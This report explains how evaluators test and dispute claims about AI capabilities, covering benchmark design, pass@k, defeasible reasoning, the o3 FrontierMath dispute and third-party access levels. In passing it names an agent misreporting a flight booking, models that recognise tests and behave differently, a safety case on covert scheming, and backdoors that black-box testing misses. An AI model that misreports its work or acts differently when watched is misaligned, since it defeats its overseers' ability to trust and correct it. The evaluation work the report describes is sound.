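# How evaluators can challenge claims about what an AI model can do

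## Capability claims and what makes a challenge valid

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a certain kind of task under certain conditions. AI companies make such claims when they release a model, researchers make them in papers, and critics make them when they argue that a model can do less than advertised. Buyers of AI products rely on these claims, as do AI companies when they decide what safeguards a new model needs. In this report, an evaluator is anyone who tests such a claim, whether they work for the developer, for a government institute or independently.

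Much of the evidence for capability claims comes from benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two benchmark results that affected the whole field. In 1987, a benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the best AI of the day could not beat crude statistical methods at transcribing speech, which helped cause a long slump in AI research. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and interest in AI research returned.

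### A benchmark and its parts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair faulty software. She collects 100 small programs, each with a known fault, and writes down what each program should do once fixed. One program might be a login system that lets people in when they leave the password blank, an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026. The 100 programs are the benchmark, and each one is an item, or task.

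A language model only takes in text and produces text, so the evaluator runs it inside software that shows it the files, lets it edit them and run commands, and stops it after an hour. This software and the prompts, tools and limits she chose make up the harness, also called a scaffold. When the model stops, a grader checks whether the repair is right. Her grader is a set of software tests, one of which tries to log in with an empty password and passes only if the login fails. Other benchmarks use an answer key, a second model or a person as the grader. If 62 of the 100 repairs pass, the model's score is 62 per cent.

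The score of 62 depends on all of these parts. Anthropic notes that evaluating an "agent", a model that acts through tools over many steps, means evaluating the harness and the model together, so the score reflects both. Graders can wrongly pass or wrongly fail an agent. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only that message will pass it. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a simulated booking task, as the test was written, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

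Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that even a clean score is an inference and not a direct measurement, because it presupposes some theory of what being capable means. The usual theory, which evaluators mostly leave unstated, comes from the testing of people. It treats the observed score as true ability plus random error:

φ = θ + ε

Here θ is the ability, and ε is an error that averages out to zero and has nothing to do with how able the test-taker is. Ask enough questions and the errors cancel. Jo and Wilson think that this fails for AI models, whose answers shift systematically with the wording of a question, with the settings of the model and with whatever else is in the prompt. They write the score on item *i* as

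φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s, r and g are the shifts that come from the phrasing x, the settings h and the context c. In the software test the settings and the context are the same for all 100 programs, so those shifts will not cancel however many programs the evaluator adds. A model that would score 75 in a good harness may go on scoring 62 in a poor one.

### What people claim on the strength of a score

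From that one result people go on to say very different things:

- The model scored 62 per cent on this benchmark.
- It is better at repairing software than a rival that scored 58.
- It can repair a fault like the one in the login system, meaning that it has done so at least once.
- It repairs such faults reliably.
- It cannot repair faults that spread over several files.
- It does the work of a software engineer.

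The bare score is a claim about what happened in a particular run. Logs of the run support it, and a rerun in the same harness can cast doubt on it. Its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the benchmark is a good test of software repair. A ranking needs more evidence, because both models must have been tested under equal conditions and the gap between them must be larger than chance would produce. With 100 items, a gap of four points could easily be chance.

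Evaluators distinguish between pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. The two can diverge quickly as k grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds on 75 per cent of its attempts. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent, and its chance of succeeding every time is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent. A developer who reports 98 per cent and a critic who reports 42 per cent can therefore both be accurate about the same agent.

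A pass rate can hide whether a model has lost the ability to do some tasks or has become less reliable at them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none. Its performance could then get worse in two ways. It might solve six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none, which means it has lost three tasks but is as reliable as before on the rest. Or it might still solve nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, which means it can do everything it could do before, but not reliably. The two cases could have the same pass rate. Six tasks solved four times each make 24 successes in 40 attempts, and so do six tasks solved three times each and three tasks solved twice each.

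The word "can" has more than one sense, and philosophers have long worried about the difference. In a simple sense, anyone who rolls a six was able to roll a six, but a stricter sense requires some control over the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bull once in a lifetime but still lacks the ability to hit it, and a good golfer who misses an easy putt but presumably had the ability to sink it. How much the distinction matters for an AI model depends on the task. One right answer to a four-option question is very weak evidence of ability, since a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If the model writes a long repair that passes demanding tests, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and even one success is strong evidence.

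No run can establish the broad claim about engineers by itself. The claim needs an argument that links 100 small repairs to a job that also includes working out what to build, and that argument can fail even if every number in it is right.

### Rebutting and undercutting

A challenger can dispute either the claim itself or the support for it. The distinction comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied reasoning that gives good but not conclusive grounds for its conclusion. His *Defeasible Reasoning* describes someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia rebuts this conclusion because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. The word of Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white would also rebut it, though less decisively. Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent.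 This gives no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert may still be right by accident, but his word no longer supports his claim. Pollock calls Simon's remark an undercutting defeater. It challenges the step from the evidence to the conclusion without disputing either one.

A rebutting challenge to a capability claim is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting challenge is evidence that the support offered for the claim does not support it, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a model scores 62 per cent on a benchmark of 100 programs to repair, and someone then finds the repaired versions of all 100 on a public website that the developer used for training. The score no longer supports the claim that the model is skilled at repair, though the model may still be excellent at it. A critic who concludes from the leak that the model cannot program is claiming more than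 the leak shows. If the developer replies with another impressive result, that result may be good evidence in its own right, but it does not fix the problem with the benchmark.

A challenge can itself be challenged, and on Pollock's account, defeating it restores the original claim. If a critic reports that a model failed a task its developer says it can do, and the developer shows that the critic's harness cut the model off halfway, the failure no longer counts and the developer's evidence supports the claim as it did before. Pollock also considers two equally reliable people who come into a windowless room, one saying that it is raining outside and the other that it is not. With nothing else to go on, it is reasonable to believe neither. The same applies when two laboratories get opposite results from the same test, until someone finds out what differed between their runs.

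### One success against many failures

In a dispute about capability, it is harder to show that a model cannot do something than that it can. A single success is enough to show that a model can do something at least once, provided that somebody has checked that the result is right, that the model produced it, and that it was neither a lucky guess nor a copied answer. Failures alone, however many, do not show that the model cannot do it.

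A failure shows what happened with one prompt, one harness and one budget. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a definition from philosophy in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It then separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A competent model may still fail because of the prompt's wording, because its safety training led it to refuse, or because it lacked a tool that any human would have had.

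Even with all of that held fixed, repeated failure doesn't prove that a model cannot do a task. Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent attempts. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only success rates above about 3 per cent. If the true rate were 3 per cent, the model would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts. If thousands of people used it for the task, some of them would succeed.

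A flawed test may also cause a long run of failures. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model scores zero on a task over many trials, the task is usually broken. One example comes from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building an operating system's kernel from source. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader checks only one location, a capable agent can fail because it saved the script elsewhere. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a known answer that passes the grader and so proves the task is possible. Evaluators ought to have one before they report a failure as an inability.

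Some inabilities follow from how a system is built. For example, we know without testing that a model with no network connection cannot send an email. Otherwise, an evaluator can at most report that a specific version of the model did not succeed with the tools, budget and elicitation (effort to get the model's best performance) used in the test. That finding is worth reporting, but it is weaker than "cannot" because the model may later succeed with a better harness.

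### When the developer is the one who says "cannot"

When a developer claims that a model can do something, the developer has the burden of proof, and a sceptic who only doubts the claim has nothing to prove. A sceptic who claims that the model cannot do it takes on a heavier burden than the developer's. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its dangerous behaviour before others do, often challenge a developer's claim that a model lacks some ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. One verified success refutes that claim, but a month without success does not prove it.

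The burden of proof shifts to the side that says a model cannot do something, because wrongly believing this can do more harm. People who wrongly believe that a model can repair software lose some money and discover the mistake, but if they wrongly believe that it cannot help make a weapon, they release the model. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) states the general principle that a safety claim should have stronger evidence when the harm from being wrong would be more severe and irreversible. Unlike most AI research, which has to show what a system can do, safety research has to show what nobody can make it do.

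One objection is that nobody could ever meet such a burden. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, because its possible inputs are endless, but compares testing to clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient either and have still made claims about medicines far easier to check and contest. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open how much testing is enough, which is what the parties usually disagree about.

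Some companies already act as if the burden of proof were theirs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. This weakens any test-based claim that a model cannot do something, but not a claim that it can.

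*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a rare case in which outsiders checked in detail a developer's claim that its model lacks a capability. Google DeepMind had argued publicly that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests on stand-in tasks indicated that Gemini did not have both. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They challenged the premise that severe harm requires such stealth by citing incidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the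 trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

If these examples succeed, they rebut the premise but only undercut the conclusion. They give no reason to think that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such harm, and they don't affect the test results. Undercutting the conclusion still matters because the developer has the burden of proof. It is less clear that the examples succeed. Both were accidents, and a defender could answer that a deliberate saboteur has to get past people who are looking for sabotage. DeepMind's paper also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's failure meets that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's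 loss does not.

The reviewers also found that the paper did not say whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. A challenger cannot test a system without knowing which parts it includes.

### What a challenge needs

Roughly, a challenge is valid when its evidence is relevant to the claim and would hold up against the replies of a well-informed defender. The formal definition belongs in the discussion of how disputes are settled. Nine things help make a challenge valid.

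| Precondition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A definite claim | The two sides test different things, and the loser can say they meant something else |
| The same system | The challenger refutes an older version, or the model without the tools that the claim assumed |
| Enough access and time | The challenger sees only what the developer chose to show, or stops before the hard cases |
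| Sound items and graders | Right answers count as wrong, or wrong ones as right |
| Answers the model has not seen | Memory passes for skill |
| Adequate elicitation | A poor prompt or harness passes for a lack of ability |
| Enough trials | Luck, good or bad, passes for a finding |
| A stated argument from test to claim | Nobody can tell which results would count against the claim |
| Someone able to decide the dispute | A correct challenge changes nothing, because each side marks its own work |

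Few challenges need all nine. The easiest to make come with a witness, a specific item that lets others check an alleged error without redoing the whole evaluation. To show that the answer key to question 17 is wrong, a challenger needs the question, the key and a reader who knows the subject, but doesn't need to run the model. The effect may be small, since one bad item in 100 can change the score by at most one percentage point. It is just as easy to challenge the inference from test to claim. Anyone can object, without collecting new data, that completing 100 small repairs does not show that a model can do an engineer's job.

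Rebutting a "cannot" claim with a success takes more work, but still not much. The challenger needs a definite claim, the right system, a sound check of the result and some assurance that the model did not copy the answer. The challenger does not need to show that elicitation was adequate, because the model succeeded. A few trials are enough, but the challenger should report the number, since one success in three attempts is a different finding from one in ten thousand. Copying matters less for dangerous abilities, because memorised instructions for a weapon do as much harm as instructions the model worked out itself.

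To challenge a claim that a model does something reliably, an evaluator needs to run enough trials to estimate the failure rate, in the same harness the claim was about. Challenging a claim that one system is better than another takes twice the work, because the evaluator has to treat both systems fairly.

To show that a developer's "can" claim is false, a critic needs nearly everything in the table. The critic must have the right version of the model, a fair harness, working test items, plenty of attempts and a serious effort at elicitation, because if any of these is missing, it could explain the failure even if the model has the capability. The broad claim about engineers is as demanding to rebut, and the critic must also argue that the failures matter to the job. A critic who cannot do all this may still be able to show, sometimes in an afternoon, that the developer has not adequately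 supported the claim.

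## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

In September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, the model scored 99.9 per cent in one harness and 63 per cent in the benchmark's standard harness. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that both figures come from the foundation's own tests. Two people could accept both figures and yet argue over whether Astra has practically solved the benchmark or still fails more than a third of it.

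An evaluator who wants to challenge a developer's announcement has to start by rewriting it as a statement that a test could disprove. Ideally, the developer agrees to the wording before anyone runs the test. To check that the statement is specific enough, the evaluator can ask whether a stranger could repeat the test from the statement alone.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmarks on language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its main audience as technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including AI developers. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and NIST took public comments on it until 31 March 2026.

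A second guide, *Best Practice*, builds on that draft and is meant for third-party evaluators. It was published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* says that evaluators should settle three things before they run a test. They should decide why they are testing, since comparing two models and assessing the risk of misuse call for different tests. They should define the construct, the ability they want to measure, and say what the definition leaves out. They should also explain why the chosen benchmark measures that construct. Someone testing "mathematical ability", for example, would have to say whether that means finding a number or writing a proof.

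The guide also lists what evaluators should record about each run, including the model version, the company hosting the model, the prompts, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and how those attempts are converted into a score.

The guide excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, and its section on objectives does not tell evaluators to name in advance a score that would count against the claim. Without such a score, both sides can say the same result supports them. The glossary comes closer to recommending one, since it describes preregistration (agreeing on the plan before testing) as best practice. Neither document requires developers to include any of these details in an announcement.

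### The details to fix

One product name can cover several snapshots, or fixed versions, of a model, so the claim has to specify the snapshot. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Meta admitted in April 2025 to promoting benchmark scores from a different version of a model from the one developers could use.

The claim should also make clear whether it is about a single model or a whole system. A chat service may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and users may be unable to tell which one answered. An evaluator can then test only the whole service, on stated dates. Even a single model can perform differently depending on who hosts it. According to the network's guide, hosts may differ in how much text they let the model take in, or may run it at lower numerical precision to save money.

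Tools can make a large difference. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, pools the results of many runs by several models on FrontierMath, the institute's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Only one of the systems, ChatGPT Agent, could search the web, and it solved 14 problems that none of the others ever solved.

The thinking budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process while working on a problem. Many developers offer several levels of reasoning effort, and the highest may not be for sale. While revising its Astra announcement, OpenAI raised an older model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent. It then told Forlini that it might change the score of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, back because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could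 not buy.

If the model attempts each problem several times, the claim must specify how those attempts are combined. A pass@k score gives credit if any of the k attempts is right, but only someone who already knows the answer can pick out the right one. Majority voting submits the most common answer and needs no answer key. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem that it gets right 30 per cent of the time. The right answer will usually win the vote if the wrong answers are all different, but will usually lose if the model makes the same mistake every time it fails. The claim should also account for any complete runs that the developer did not report.

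The claim needs to specify the version of the benchmark and the number of problems, because benchmark makers add, correct and remove problems. It also needs a rule for scoring failures that are not the model's fault. In July 2025, Epoch ran xAI's Grok 4 on 48 of FrontierMath's hardest problems. It solved one, a score of 2 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that network errors or timeouts affected eight of the 48, and that Epoch's rule generally led to these being marked incorrect. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19 per cent. The rule was defensible, but a reader who sees only "2 per cent" cannot know that the score partly reflects problems with xAI's servers.

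The last two details are the metric and the threshold. If a model solves 29 of 290 very hard problems, a developer can say that it "can solve" such problems, and a critic can say that it can't, since it fails nine times out of ten. Claiming instead that the model "solves at least 25 per cent on one attempt each" prevents this disagreement.

### The dispute over o3 and FrontierMath

In late 2024 and early 2025, many people argued about a claim that left most of these details open. Later models have far surpassed the one in dispute, but the same kind of argument still arises.

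Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. OpenAI presented a new model, o3, on 20 December 2024. OpenAI's chart showed a score of 25.2 per cent for o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In the livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that all the models then on offer scored below 2 per cent, and that with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, rather than during training.

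OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch published its own result, about 10 per cent, on 18 April. Almost every detail of the two tests differed or may have differed.

| Detail | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A version from before the release | The released version |
| Harness | OpenAI's own, unknown to Epoch | Epoch's own, with a Python tool |
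| Thinking budget | "Aggressive", with no figure | Probably about 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Attempts | Unknown to Epoch | One submitted answer per problem |
| Items | Possibly the 180 problems of the November 2024 version | 290 problems of the February 2025 version |
| Score | 25.2 per cent | About 10 per cent |

The figure of 100,000 tokens is inferred from Epoch's current instructions, which set a limit of one million, and from the tenfold increase Epoch made in November 2025 after models had increasingly run into the old limit. Epoch said the gap could be explained by a more powerful harness at OpenAI, more test-time compute, or the different set of problems.

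The difference in problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. Suppose that OpenAI used the 180 problems, that o3 solved 45 of them, and that the later 290 include all 180. Even if o3 had failed all 110 added problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16 per cent.

OpenAI's figure of 25.2 per cent also could not have come from a single run over the 180 problems, because 45 right answers make 25.0 per cent and 46 make 25.6 per cent. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a different number of problems.

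There is better evidence that the way OpenAI ran the model mattered. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of o3 gave two scores, one of 10 per cent or less and one of 25 per cent or more. If both came from the same snapshot and the same problems, OpenAI's settings alone produced a gap as large as the one Epoch later found. The announcement of a smaller model, o3-mini, also gave two such scores. OpenAI reported 32 per cent with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11 per cent from the public version. Glazer had seen the model's working from the high-scoring run and said it was extremely long, with the model using the extra length to catch its own errors and start again. He thought the run might also have involved majority voting or other techniques, but Epoch did not know.

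Results on a different benchmark give some idea of how much computing can affect a score. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested the early version of o3 on 100 visual puzzles. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7 per cent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. The effect on FrontierMath could have been larger or smaller.

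The snapshot had also changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes the released o3 as fine-tuned for chat and other products, and able to take in images, unlike the early version. OpenAI had told the foundation that the released version did not offer the computing available to the early one. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said in a livestream that the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use, and that its benchmark results might differ as a result. Because the model and the computing budget changed together, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from each.

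### Who owned the questions

A separate objection concerned OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark. Fortune (2025) noted that FrontierMath's problems were supposed to be "new and unpublished", so that no model could have been trained on them. On the day of the o3 announcement, it emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

Criticism followed in January 2025, and Epoch AI explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to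 reveal OpenAI's involvement. It requested this permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but did not say who owned the problems or had access to them.

Epoch admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough, and that the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch told critics that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open from the start. According to The Decoder, he also said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout.

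The April test did not provide that check because OpenAI had access to most of the 290 problems. Epoch calls them "private" in the sense that the public has not seen them.

### Which parts of the challenge succeeded

Epoch's result shows that the o3 available to the public in April 2025 would not solve a quarter of FrontierMath's problems under Epoch's conditions. That mattered to buyers, who would naturally have assumed that the December figure described the product. But Chen's claim was about a version that OpenAI ran internally with a great deal of computing power, so a challenger would have needed that version and those settings to show that he was wrong.

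The objection about ownership is an undercutting challenge that partly succeeds. OpenAI's access to the answers is a good reason not to rely on its score without an independent check, and Glazer said as much. But it is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept its word, it could have benefited from having the problems, for example by trying several settings and keeping those that worked best on this benchmark.

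As far as the public evidence shows, neither company said anything false about the scores. Chen stated the main condition in the same sentence as the figure, and the published results included the lower score. Epoch released its own figure with reasons why it might not be comparable. But many people came away with the false belief that o3 as a product scores 25 per cent.

OpenAI still deserves some blame for that misunderstanding. Chen compared an internal version of o3, with a computing budget that customers would not get, to products that other companies were selling. A fairer comparison would have used o3's lower score of about 10 per cent, which was still well ahead of the other products' 2 per cent, so OpenAI had little need for the more flattering one. Epoch's failing was that it left out facts the contributors and the public needed to judge the score.

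### Where FrontierMath stands now

The best score on FrontierMath had risen to 40.7 per cent by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. By September 2026 it was 94 per cent, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). These figures are not strictly comparable with o3's, because Epoch released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. In the part it had used to test o3, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

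Tier 4, a set of harder problems Epoch added in 2025, is nearly exhausted as well. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the second version of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, so the score is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems. On 12 September 2026, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that Astra had solved the last remaining problem, which meant AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. This differs from a score of 100 per cent, which would require one model to solve them all in a single test.

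### The o3 claim in testable form

The claim that most people took from the December announcement can be written as follows:

> The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solves at least 25 per cent of the 290 private problems in the February 2025 version of FrontierMath when it is run in Epoch's harness with a Python tool, at Epoch's reasoning setting and token limit, and with one submitted answer per problem.

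Epoch tested this claim, and it is false. Chen's own claim is harder to write down, because only OpenAI can supply the tools (T), the token limit (N), the number of attempts (k) and the method of combining them (M). OpenAI would also have to confirm the set of problems.

> The version of o3 that OpenAI tested in December 2024 solves at least 25 per cent of the 180 problems in the November 2024 version of FrontierMath. It does so as a single model in OpenAI's internal harness, with tools T, at most N tokens per attempt, and k attempts per problem combined by method M. A program checks its answers against Epoch's. The claim is false if a rerun under these conditions falls below 25 per cent by more than chance can explain.

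## Getting access, time and independence

Epoch could not test Chen's claim about o3 because it had neither the December version of the model nor OpenAI's settings. Instead, it tested the version that OpenAI later released. Outside evaluators often lack this kind of access, and the claims they can challenge depend largely on what the developer lets them use.

An evaluator with an ordinary account can rebut a claim that a model cannot do something by getting it to succeed once. But a customer who watches a model fail often can't tell why. A safety filter may have blocked the answer, or the developer's hidden instructions may have steered the model away from it. Query limits may also prevent the customer from making enough attempts to settle the question. And if the dispute is about whether a model is safe to release, customers get access too late to test it before the release.

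### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but most of the scheme applies to any capability claim.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave each token, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on her own examples). White-box access gives access to the rest of the model's workings, including its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt) and gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect its output). Charnock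 and colleagues combine these types of access with information and time into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, visible reasoning, versions without refusals, versions from earlier in training, the option to switch off safety filters | The developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), its tools, an outline of the training data, how the safeguards perform, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
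| AL2 | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks each token, the safety filters' responses | Tool configurations, a detailed description of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to the safety filters | A breakdown of the training data, the design of the developer's harness, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

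Access to versions without refusals matters most when testing for dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer might say that its model cannot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If an evaluator puts 100 questions on this to the public version and it declines to answer 90, she learns that the model usually refuses, but very little about what it knows. With AL1 access, she can put the same questions to a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. If that version answers well, the developer's claim is false, although the public version may still be unlikely to help anyone grow the virus.

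The model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, can help explain a failure. It may show that the model misread the question or decided not to answer, but it isn't always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

An evaluator at AL1 can't conclude much from finding nothing, because she can only try the prompts she thinks of. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box testing has proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. She also has to take the developer's word about its own tests. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but it doesn't include evidence that an evaluator can check.

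Token probabilities, which come with AL2, make it possible to measure how likely a rare answer is. A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

If a dangerous answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the model will give it about once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who tried 1,000 times would probably never see it. If she had the probabilities, she could calculate how often it will appear. This works best for short answers. There are countless ways to repair a program correctly, or for a model that reasons first to reach the same answer, so in these cases she still has to run the model many times.

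Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach, but whether an evaluator can use it to rebut a claim depends on what the claim covers. If she trains a model on several hundred examples of malicious code and the new snapshot writes working malicious code, she has not rebutted a claim about the model exactly as the developer released it. But if customers can fine-tune the model too, a claim that it is safe to release has to cover the versions they could make. The AI Evaluator Forum, a recently founded body for organisations that test AI, recommends that evaluators get fine-tuning access when customers can fine-tune the model.

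AL2 also helps with undercutting challenges, since an evaluator who knows how the developer ran its tests can criticise them without running her own. She might find that a reassuring result came from only 20 questions. At AL3 she can read the transcripts and see whether the model failed because it reached its limit or because the test was broken.

Full transcripts might also have helped Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour. It found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the test. Evaluators can also investigate by searching a model's activations for traces of concepts such as lying. As of January 2026, however, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues. The case for AL3 therefore rests on results from models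 whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public.

None of the three levels includes lasting access to the same snapshot, although the paper calls this important for replication. If one laboratory reports in March that a model solved 40 per cent of a set of tasks, and the developer updates the model in May, a second laboratory that gets 30 per cent in June can't tell whether the first made a mistake or the update lowered the score. A developer may also keep changing a model during a 20-business-day test before release, so the findings describe a version nobody will use.

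The labels can also mislead. The paper says AL1 leaves too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, but it gives AL1 evaluators 20 business days, which it elsewhere treats as enough for both. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning at AL2 instead of AL1. An evaluator who reports having had AL1 access should therefore list what it included.

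### What evaluators have received

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, though elsewhere in the paper they say one week. Testers of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't build new tests or repeat those that went wrong. As far as they could tell, no developer had ever given outsiders more than 20 business days.

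A short test period favours the claim that a model cannot do something, because five days of failure may only mean that the evaluator's harness wasn't working properly yet.

Developers have sometimes given deeper access for a particular purpose. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had let British and American government evaluators test several versions of their safety filters and told them about known weaknesses. But no developer appeared to have told evaluators more about its training data than the outline AL1 requires.

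In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. A paper published with the launch proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the external evaluations AI companies currently allow are similar to Level 1, the lowest.

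Some reviews in 2026 had more time or access. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had three months, though they examined an argument and did not test the model. METR's reviews of Anthropic used internal data.

Evaluators also have limited capacity. The AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues, or about one every three and a half weeks. If each test had taken the full 20 business days, some would have had to overlap.

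### What the standards and rules require

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the features they are testing. Where relevant, they should also get the system prompt, information about training, the developer's earlier test results and any known vulnerabilities. This is a useful checklist before signing a contract, but evaluators and developers could still disagree about how much access is enough.

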